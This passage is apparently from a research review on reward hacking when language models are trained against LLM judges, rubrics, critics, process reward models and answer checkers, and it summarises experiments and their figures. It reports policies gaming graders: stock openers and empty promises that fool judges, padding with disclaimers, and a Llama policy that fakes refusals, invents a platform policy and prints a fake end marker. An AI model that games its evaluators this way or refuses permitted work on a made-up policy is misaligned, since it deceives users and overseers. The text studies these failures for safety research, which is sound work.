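Zhao and colleagues discovered a more basic failure when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the policy moved sharply away from the original model. When they gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions, 94.26% of its responses consisted entirely of the same stock phrase, which introduced a solution without giving one, and most of the rest were similar. The judge marked about 90% of these responses as correct.

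This resembles the "python" run in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, where the model learned a rewarded shortcut instead of solving the problem. Model-written solutions often begin with a stock opener, so the policy only had to learn to stop after it. The collapse occurred in a single run, but Gupta and Joshi report a similar result from Li and colleagues, in which 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly to empty outputs.

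To find out how common the weakness was, Zhao and colleagues tested ten near-empty responses on five sets of questions. Some were blank or a single punctuation mark, and the others were stock openers in several languages. The judges had the reference answer, and general-purpose models were also prompted to output NO if a response was unclear or incomplete. The table compares the false-positive rates with each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a public benchmark of ordinary answers with human-checked labels.

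| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Near-empty responses accepted, average | Near-empty responses accepted, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 92.50% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.95% | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.30% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.15% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.05% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.00% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 95.70% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

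Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o are almost equally accurate on ordinary answers, but Qwen accepts near-empty ones more than four times as often. A developer who checked only ordinary accuracy would miss this difference. The worst cases matter more than the averages because a single string that works is enough for a policy to exploit the judge. Models from four developers accepted the same strings, so the weakness isn't limited to judges from the policy's own family. These models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and newer ones may do better.

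Larger judges were not reliably safer. In the Qwen2.5 series, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters combined low false-positive rates with good agreement, while the 32- and 72-billion versions accepted more empty responses. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large model solves the problem itself and then compares its own answer with the reference, ignoring the response. They found support for this by removing the question from the prompt, which cut Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder mathematics. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of open-ended questions, where judges often need the question to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Having the judge reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts helped some judges and hurt others.

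### Training a judge to reject openers

Zhao and colleagues propose training the judge on examples of the failure. They started with 160,000 graded responses from an earlier project and added 20,000 new ones. For each new one, they had GPT-4o-mini write a solution, kept only its first sentence, and labelled it NO. After fine-tuning, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted 0.1% of near-empty responses on average and 2.9% in the worst case. None of the ten test strings appeared in the added data. The model's accuracy on ordinary answers was 94.45%, so it had not simply learned to reject more.

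Most of the improvement in the average came from ordinary training in grading. A model fine-tuned only on the original 160,000 examples accepted 1.1% of near-empty responses on average. The extra examples mattered more in the worst case, where that model still accepted 11.5%.

A more serious limitation is that Zhao and colleagues never trained a policy with the hardened judge. They tested it only on fixed strings, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new responses and repeats the ones that score well. Li and colleagues did train a policy with a similarly repaired judge. Gupta and Joshi report that retraining a judge on the tokens that had fooled it reduced the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses. A new search still found tokens that fooled the hardened judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. Hardening seems worth doing, but it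 doesn't remove the need to watch for new exploits.

### The same rubrics with a weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI designed their experiment to separate a judge's mistakes from faults in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, with everything else the same. On responses from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, agreed with the reference panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

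The reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, each from a different developer. It graded the policy's responses during training but never supplied the reward. Because the panel and the training judge used the same rubric, any gap between their scores came from how they applied it.

Training with the weak judge improved the policy at first, but the panel's score then levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score went from 0.25 to a peak of about 0.38 and ended at 0.36. The training reward rose throughout, so it didn't show that the improvement had stopped.

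Mahmoud and colleagues measure the undeserved gains with an exploitation rate. They compare checkpoints 25 training steps apart. For criterion $k$ of question $i$, let $N_{i,k}$ be 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not credit it at the previous checkpoint, and let $U_{i,k}$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. Then

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}\,U_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}}.$$

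If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

| Run | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed nearly the same rise under the weak medical judge, so the more capable policy did not avoid the problem, though each configuration was trained only once.

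The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy isn't getting better at fooling the judge. Once real improvement slows, mistaken credits make up a larger share of new credits. The policy also writes a new response at each checkpoint, so a borderline criterion can lose its credit, regain it and count as new again. The gap between the training reward and the panel's score is firmer evidence than the exploitation rate.

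Scores on HealthBench, a separate benchmark that grades medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, support the same conclusion. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. The paper reports that this policy lost a quarter of its gain, although the paper's own scores give about a fifth. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level.

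The panel's verdicts can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how well the graders agreed with medical and science experts on a separate set of responses, using a score that weights met and unmet criteria equally. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, the strong training judge scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and the weak judge scored 76.3 and 74.5. Because the strong judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, some of the 15–21% of its new credits that the panel rejected may be reasonable disagreements.

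### Detecting the plateau without a panel

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no external grader. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, have it write ten responses to each question, and measure how probable those responses are with and without the rubric. The difference, which they call the self-internalization gap, shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it.

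The gap tracked the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run. Under the weak judges, the gap stopped closing within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the training reward continued to rise. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training. It would not reveal a fault in the rubric, because the rubric defines the target.

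The same measurements show that these policies still had much to learn about the rubrics. The untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when its prompt included the rubric. That is about twice the best score of the policy trained with the weak judge, which answered without the rubric. The untrained model could already satisfy most of the criteria when it knew them, so much of the training task was to learn which content the rubrics usually reward.

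### When the rubric is the problem

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues took the final policy from the strong medical run and had the three panel models compare it with the model before training. With the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. (The paper's table of votes gives 82.2% when ties are left out.)

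The judges without the rubric also rated the responses on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A likely explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and only 8.6% to things it should avoid or get right. Rubric writers can easily list the facts a good answer needs, but listing every way it could mislead or ramble is nearly impossible. During training, the share of criteria for required content that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its performance on the other criteria fell slightly. The largest increase was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

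A more accurate judge cannot fix this, because it would give the same credit for the same added material. This is a specification error, as described in the opening section. Judge quality still affected the size of the decline. The overall rating fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weak judge, but by less than half as much with the strong judge (0.95 and 0.31).

How serious the remaining decline is depends on whether the judges without the rubric had the right priorities. Their prompt included a score for conciseness, a warning about false claims, and an instruction to mark a long list with several errors below a short accurate answer. These instructions penalized what the policy had learned to do, and no human readers compared the same pairs. The factual decline also seems to come mostly from responses making more claims. As responses met more of the content criteria,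 they made more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. A patient may still be worse off with a longer answer that contains more errors.

The effect was much smaller on HealthBench questions, whose rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to errors and undesirable content. The overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41, and the judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on about 57% of untied pairs. This is consistent with the explanation, but it isn't a controlled test of the rubric's balance. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest reweighting the criteria, adding specific penalties or updating rubrics during training, but tested none of these.

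### How accurately do judges apply a single criterion?

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,486 individual criteria from instruction-following tasks. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and on unmet ones. A judge that guesses at random scores 50%, and the Youden index is twice the balanced accuracy minus one.

Eighteen judges were tested, ten on an easy set and twelve on a hard set, with four of them tested on both. Balanced accuracy ranged from 63.79% to 89.87% on the easy set and from 55.65% to 84.81% on the hard set, so $J$ on the hard set ranged from about 0.11 to 0.70. (Gupta and Joshi mistakenly attribute the hard-set range to all 18 judges.) GPT-4o scored 84.41% on the easy set and 55.97% on the hard set. On hard criteria from tasks with several simultaneous constraints, it scored 48.51%, slightly worse than guessing.

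These scores reflect performance on disputed criteria more than everyday grading. Pan and colleagues had four models grade whole checklists and discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The same models then graded each remaining criterion separately. Criteria that now got a unanimous verdict became the easy set. For the others, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 reviewed the arguments, and the cases where those two agreed became the hard set.

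This procedure affects the ranking. OpenAI's o3, which helped write the labels, has the top score on the hard set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the lowest, but it was one of the four models whose disagreements defined the set, so the selection counted against it. Human annotators agreed with the labels on only 85% of a sample, so even a judge that always matched the humans would not score close to 100%.

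Pan and colleagues also found that judges did better when they graded one criterion at a time. With reasoning allowed throughout, GPT-4.1 scored 82.17% when grading criteria separately and 70.44% when grading whole checklists, and Qwen2.5-32B scored 77.38% and 69.90%. The benchmark probably exaggerates the benefit, because its easy set consists of criteria that GPT-4.1 and other models had resolved by grading them separately. When Mahmoud and colleagues tried separate grading on ordinary medical criteria, agreement with experts changed by less than 1.5 points.

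### The case for using judges

The main argument for judges is that many tasks have no other automatic grader. For example, a program can't tell whether a medical answer explains a risk clearly. A good judge can also produce real gains, as the HealthBench results with the strong judge show. Those gains call for some caution, because HealthBench also uses a rubric and a language-model grader, and the judges without a rubric slightly preferred the untrained model on the same benchmark.

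Rubrics make a judge's mistakes easier to find, because a developer can check the verdict on each criterion instead of a single score such as 6 out of 10. A developer can also have a program check some criteria instead of the judge. Pan and colleagues found that all four judges in their error analysis had trouble checking format and structure, and they suggest using rule-based checks for these where possible.

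The evidence that rubrics raise agreement between judges is limited. Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same responses from one model. When the judges marked whole checklists without reasoning, their scores ranged from 55% to 80%. When they reasoned about each criterion separately, the range narrowed to 62–74%. Both methods used rubrics, so the comparison is evidence for applying a rubric more carefully, not for using a rubric instead of none. Closer agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since judges can share the same mistakes.

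Careful grading costs more. Grading each criterion separately takes one judge call per criterion, and the medical and science rubrics in the sample that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed averaged about 26 criteria per question. Their strong judge also cost much more to run than GPT-4o-mini, which they give as one reason developers still train with weak judges.

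## Does a reward model that writes out its reasoning fail less?

A critic that reasons before giving a verdict usually agrees with human labels more often than one that does not. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that generative reward models typically beat discriminative ones built on the same base model, especially at picking the best of several finished answers. Training a policy is a harder test, because the policy keeps changing its answers in response to the critic's scores. The evidence from training is less favourable, partly because of how developers train the critics.

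### Training a critic on its verdicts

Developers usually train a generative reward model by reinforcement learning, with the reward model as the policy. Each training example has a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response people preferred. The model writes several critiques of the pair, each ending in a verdict, and a program gives each critique a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. GRPO then reinforces all the reasoning before a matching verdict, whether or not that reasoning is sound.

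*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) traces the problem to the number of possible answers. A mathematics question has so many that a model rarely gets the right one through invalid reasoning, but a comparison of two responses has only two, so random guessing earns the reward half the time. Developers of mathematics models often remove or rewrite multiple-choice questions for this reason, but a critic that compares pairs always has two options.

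The team measured how often critics are right for the wrong reasons using HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators explain their preferences in writing. A language model compared each critique with the annotator's and counted it as flawed if the two were too different. Among correct verdicts, the critique was flawed in 26.10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a critic. These figures include some sound critiques that raised different points from the annotator's.

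A critic that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason can teach the wrong behavior to a policy trained on its verdicts. For example, a user might write that a presentation went terribly, and the critic might prefer the kinder of two replies because it has bullet points. The verdict is right for this pair, but a policy trained with that critic can earn reward by adding bullet points to unkind replies.

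### Comparing the critic's reasons with a person's

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, propose a measure called rationale consistency. GPT-5 first splits each annotator's explanation from HelpSteer3 into separate, concrete reasons, and the team keeps examples with three to seven of them. The critic must list five reasons of its own before its verdict. Another language model then gives each pairing of a human reason $i$ with a critic's reason $j$ a score $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 for how well they match. Each reason can be used only once, which stops a single vague remark from matching everything. If $\pi$ is a set of pairings that obeys this rule and $R_h$ is the list of human reasons, the score for one example is

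$$\frac{1}{|R_h|}\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij},$$

and rationale consistency is the average over all examples.

In one example, a user asked for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the response that the human expert preferred. o3's explanation pointed out that the other response broke the limit and never named the game. It matched three of the expert's four reasons, while o3-mini's matched none. o3-mini did not check the length of the advertisements, but its explanation listed as strengths the emojis and a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters, which a policy could easily learn to write.

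The same difference appears across the benchmark. Among the 19 models tested, o3 and o3-mini had similar verdict accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash also had similar accuracy but differed clearly in consistency. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on consistency. These scores can understate how well a model reasons, because the measure gives no credit for a valid reason that the annotator left out, and a critic limited to five reasons can't score above 5/7 when the annotator gave seven. The ranking of models looks more reliable than the absolute scores. It barely changed when a different model did the matching, and it was similar on a creative-writing set with different annotators (rank correlation 0.85).

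The paper calls correct verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually means that a model pretends to share its trainers' goals. Nothing in these measurements suggests pretence, and a shortcut that training rewarded is enough to explain them.

Training the critic on verdicts alone made the shortcuts worse. Its rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21 on HelpSteer3 and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing. The share of reasons in which it praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 17.76% to 61.97%, as though it had picked the winner before writing its reasons.

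Wang, Liu and colleagues therefore multiply the reward for the verdict by a reward for the reasons, so that a critique needs both to score well. The reward for the reasons is average precision, which depends on how many of the critic's reasons match human ones and how early the matching reasons appear. With four human reasons, a critic whose first and third reasons match gets $(1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42$. If its second and third match instead, it gets $(1/2 + 2/3)/4 = 0.29$. Both rewards are necessary, because when the team rewarded only the reasons, the critic produced verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

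With the combined reward, rationale consistency rose to 0.37 on HelpSteer3 but only to 0.25 on creative writing, barely above the untrained model's score. The team then used the critics to train policies and tested them on Arena Hard v2, where a language-model judge compares responses with a baseline model's.

| Policy | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 41.1% | 12.6% |
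| Critic trained on verdicts only | 62.0% | 19.1% |
| Critic trained on verdicts and reasons | 69.1% | 21.2% |

The 7-point gain in creative writing is well outside the confidence intervals, but the intervals for hard prompts overlap. A language model also graded this test, so the gain is only as reliable as that model's grades.

### Rewarding a critique only when its main reason is right

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same fault with a yes-or-no test. A second model, the meta-judge, compares the critique with a reference explanation and decides whether the critique identifies what really separated the two responses. The critic gets a reward of 1 only if its verdict is right and its critique passes. Gemini 3 Pro prepared the reference explanations, using human reviews where they existed and otherwise explaining a label it had been given. This needs far less human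 writing than the Qwen and Fudan method, but it makes the critic's reward depend on what another model treats as a good reason.

On HelpSteer3, the share of correct verdicts that failed the test was 11.7% for GPT-5 with reasoning, 37.9% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 59.0% for RRM-32B, a specialised critic. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate, 5.6%, but it had also written the references and judged the matches.

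RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B had almost the same verdict accuracy (74.7% and 74.1%). Qwen3-14B's failure rate was 40.0%. When Lai and colleagues used each as the reward model to train a Qwen3-8B policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on outside benchmarks, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

They also trained Qwen3-14B as a critic in two ways and used each critic to train the same policy, which initially averaged 53.9 across eight benchmarks.

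| Critic | Verdict accuracy | Right verdicts with failed critiques | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, untrained as a critic | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Trained with R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

Training the critic only on verdicts made it more accurate but hardly more useful. R-Align did better, but the policy trained with it improved over the starting model only on the three benchmarks graded by language models, where its average rose from 47.4 to 69.5. On the five benchmarks that a program can grade, which cover mathematics, science, code and precise instructions, the average fell from 57.8 to 57.0 with R-Align and to 55.8 with the verdict-only critic. R-Align beat verdict-only training on both groups of benchmarks, so learning to please a judge can't explain all of its advantage.

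Lai and colleagues measured how often each critic they tested gave both a right verdict and a sound critique. This share correlated with the policy's later score at 0.92 to 0.96, while verdict accuracy alone correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38. But they compared only a handful of critics, whose verdict accuracies on HelpSteer3 all lie between about 73% and 76%. Any measure that varies so little will correlate weakly with results.

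Grading the reasons also creates another reward source that can be wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested two ways of grading critiques with a language model, using 49 examples they had labelled by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time when asked directly whether a critique was correct, and 92% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with a human critique. GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, improved from 27% to 73%. Rewarding recall, the share of the human's points that the graded critique covers, tended to cause reward hacking, probably because listing more points can only raise recall. The team used a score that also penalises extra points.

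### Policies that fooled the gold standard

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges that reason hold up better during training. Since people can't grade every checkpoint, the researchers used gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge and treated its scores as the truth. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of those scores.

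The non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores (distillation), and were then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's. Each judge then supplied the reward for training policies on new prompts for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge evaluated the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts but never supplied their reward.

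Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while the gold judge's score fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak gold score, and a penalty for drifting from the original model did not prevent the fall. With reasoning judges, the gold score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, so by the experiment's own measure, reasoning prevented reward hacking.

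The outputs, however, showed that a policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B had learned to trick the judge. When asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful, it refused, claiming that platform policy forbade writing text of any kind. It then printed a fake end-of-response marker, added a note praising the refusal, and made up a policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. It used this strategy consistently in the more than 100 outputs that Liu and colleagues read. They had already put rules against such tricks in the judge's prompt, and adding rules aimed at this pattern did not help gpt-oss-120b detect it.

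The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama policy's outputs to the baseline's 89.6% of the time, which placed the 8-billion-parameter model above DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 and just below o3, which scored 92.4%. On hard prompts, it scored a more ordinary 39.1%. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, almost level with o3 on both. One of its tricks was to add requirements to the user's request that its own response already met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's. The policies trained from Qwen models did not score as high on this benchmark.

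A judge's agreement with the gold standard before training does not explain which policies learned to fool it. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' gold score in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | fell |
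| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | fell |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | rose |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | rose |

Longer reasoning also helped. An 8B judge distilled from short reasoning (43 tokens on average) led to more severe hacking than one that averaged 200 tokens, and policies trained with either scored lower with the gold judge than those trained with a judge that averaged 982. The 982-token judge needed a lot of compute, because hosting the reasoning judges took as many GPUs as training the policy.

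Distillation may have made the deception transfer. A reasoning judge trained to copy the gold judge's reasoning has probably copied some of its blind spots too, so a policy that learns to fool the copy also fools the original. A judge trained only on scores would have different blind spots, and exploiting those would lower the gold score. Distillation can't be the whole explanation, though, because the outputs also fooled GPT-4.1, which played no part in training the judge.

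This result is a problem for anyone who uses a stronger model as ground truth, because a rising gold score may mean either that the policy has improved or that its exploits now work on the gold judge too. A falling gold score is still good evidence of reward hacking. Some of the encouraging results above have this weakness. Wang, Liu and colleagues' 7-point gain was measured on the same creative-writing test, and R-Align's training used gpt-oss-120b as its meta-judge. Neither paper reports outputs like the fake refusals, but the scores alone can't rule them out.

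A panel of judges from several developers, like the one Mahmoud and colleagues used to check rubric judges, should be harder to fool than one gold judge. Both models fooled here came from OpenAI, so the experiment doesn't show how much harder. Reading a sample of outputs takes less work than running a panel, and Liu and colleagues found the problem that way.

### Models that score each step

After each step, some process reward models estimate the chance that the solution will reach the right answer, while others judge whether the step itself is correct. Step scores can show where an argument went wrong, which helps a program search among partial solutions. According to the survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues, the advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where rewards for whole answers can do better and policies may hack the step scores.

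In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, using only a process reward model's score as the reward. With Skywork's model, the reward was the estimated chance of success after the final step. It rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With Qwen's model, which looks for errors, the reward was the lowest score of any step. It reached 1.0 within 100 training steps as accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write one sentence promising to solve the problem step by step and then stop, because a solution with no mathematics contains no wrong step.

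The 43% figure that Gupta and Joshi cite comes from the Skywork run. Tiwari and colleagues had a language model reword the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 for the original model's solutions, 0.641 for the trained policy's and 0.472 for the reworded versions. Rewording therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the remaining 57% to content, but accuracy was so close to zero that little of that content can have been correct mathematics.

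Tests on fixed solutions did little to predict these failures. Rewording ordinary solutions changed a larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average. Tiwari and colleagues also searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. Some raised the small Skywork model's average score on new problems from 0.305 to 0.924, but none worked on Qwen's model, the one that gave full reward for an empty promise.

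The experiment shows that these models will reward worthless solutions, but the test was harsh. The policy could solve almost none of the problems, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. Correct solutions would have a better chance of competing with the tricks on problems that the policy can often solve.

### A model that grades its own answers

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on grade-school arithmetic problems without a written critique or an answer key. The model, with its current weights, read each of its own solutions along with the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to above 90%, close to what training with the answer key achieved.

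When training continued well past that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, repeating the final answer many times and making empty claims that it was the only logical conclusion. Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, because the policy learned phrases that most of the models accepted.

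Giving the evaluator a small number of known answers helped. When Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answer in its prompt for 10% of problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly.

This looks inconsistent with Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, where a perfect grader on one step in ten could not stop the "python" collapse. One likely reason for the difference is that the policy here was already solving most problems when the exploit appeared, so it could return to behavior it had already learned. The form of the reward may also have helped. The reward is the logarithm of a probability, so it can't rise above zero but can fall far below it. Once an exploit works on every ungrounded response in a group, all their rewards are close to zero and the group has almost no effect on the policy. A confident "No" from an evaluator that can see the right answer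 gives a large penalty, which the algorithm does not shrink by dividing by the standard deviation. A few grounded problems can then outweigh many ungrounded ones. It is unknown whether 1% would be enough on harder tasks.

### Probabilities as rewards

A judge's stated confidence is often too high, which makes its scores hard to compare across problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, try to correct this without any written reasoning. Their judge, a 26-billion-parameter model with an added output layer, reads a solution and gives a probability $p$ that the final answer is correct. They ask the question with the two options in both orders and average the results. They then adjust the probability with

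$$r = \sigma\big(a\cdot\operatorname{logit}(p) + b\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squashes any number to between 0 and 1, logit does the reverse, and 1,024 labelled answers from other models fix $a$ and $b$ before training. If the adjustment works, about 80% of the answers that get a reward of 0.8 should be right.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps on mathematics problems, changing only the reward.

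| Reward | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge built on the same base model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The random-reward run is a useful control for a Qwen model, and it shows that most of the gain came from the reward. The calibrated judge's probabilities for the policy's own answers were off by an average of 7.4 percentage points, compared with 14.1 for the ordinary judge. The calibrated judge's average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, so the run trained with it showed no sign of reward hacking.

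It is less clear how much of this is due to calibration. The ordinary judge had the same adjustment and averaging over orders, so the two judges differ in how they get a probability from the model. The 1.3-point gap between the resulting policies is within the noise of a single run. The adjustment can't reorder the answers to a given problem, since it always maps a higher probability to a higher reward. If a policy finds a trick that makes the judge prefer a wrong answer to a right one, calibrating the scores afterwards won't reverse that preference.

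Calibration can also fail when the problems change. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17% were right. The policy trained with the judge reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for the one trained with the answer key, although that difference could also be noise. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting the adjustment on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. Both work for the company that built the judge, and they ran each reward only once. Liu and colleagues' policies took at least 700 steps before their gold scores rose sharply, so 100 steps without hacking is weak evidence about a longer run.

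## How do answer checkers, test suites and proof checkers fail?

Developers often trust programs more than models as graders, partly because a confident tone or a polite opening has no effect on a program. DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, popularised training on verifiable rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, its developers chose rule-based rewards because these resist hacking. A 2026 survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal goes further and treats reward hacking as practically solved by such rewards, on the grounds that no model can fool a compiler or a proof checker.

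The claim about compilers is true, but a compiler only shows that a program compiles, and designers rarely want to reward only that. Someone still has to write the code that extracts the answer, compares it with something and turns the result into a score. Most of the errors below come from that code or from the choice of what to check.

### Answer checkers

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response, usually by looking for a box or a stock phrase. It then normalises the text, for example by removing spaces and dollar signs, and tests whether the answer is equivalent to the answer key. An error at any of these steps can make it reject a correct answer. If the key is "0.5" and a response ends with "the probability is 1/2", a checker that compares strings gives zero reward, while one that converts both to numbers gives full reward. Some checkers also use an algebra package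 to recognise that $(x+1)^2$ equals $x^2+2x+1$.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested these steps without anyone labeling answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning and gave each rewrite to the checker as a response, so every rejection is provably wrong. The audit covered four checkers, two of which are settings of the same library, Hugging Face's Math-Verify. The first column of figures below excludes formats that a checker does not claim to handle, and the second includes them, using Xin's counts.

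| Checker | Accepted, formats it claims to handle | Accepted, all rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | 87% |
| Cascade of string, numeric and algebraic checks | 87.3% | 87% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 80% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 42% |

Each checker's figure in the range from 53.8% to 95.2% covers a different set of formats, although Xin describes the range as a spread on identical inputs. On the full set of rewrites, the range is slightly wider, from 42% to 87%. The two Math-Verify settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites, so changing one option can change the reward for a large share of unusual answers. Without the roughly 2,000 synthetic reference answers, acceptance in the claimed formats ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%.

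Answer checkers sometimes treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. The string normaliser rejected 25.4% of rewrites between fractions and decimals, and Math-Verify's plain-expression setting rejected 19.1%.

Many other failures had more trivial causes. Math-Verify's default setting accepted one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of that setting's failures, and Xin concludes that careless string handling is the main problem and difficult mathematics a minor one. However, the 93.0% figure depends heavily on the mix of tests. Half of the rewrites changed whitespace or punctuation and only 2% changed set notation, but the checker rejected about 37% of each kind. The audit also does not show how often a policy would write a stray full stop where the checker reads the answer.

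The cascade had a different fault. It returned no verdict on 12.7% of rewrites and was right about all the others. In training, a missing verdict usually means no reward, so the policy sees the same thing as a rejection. The cascade also accepted some wrong answers, because it treats a response $a$ as equal to the reference $b$ when

$$|a-b| \le 10^{-4}\,|b|.$$

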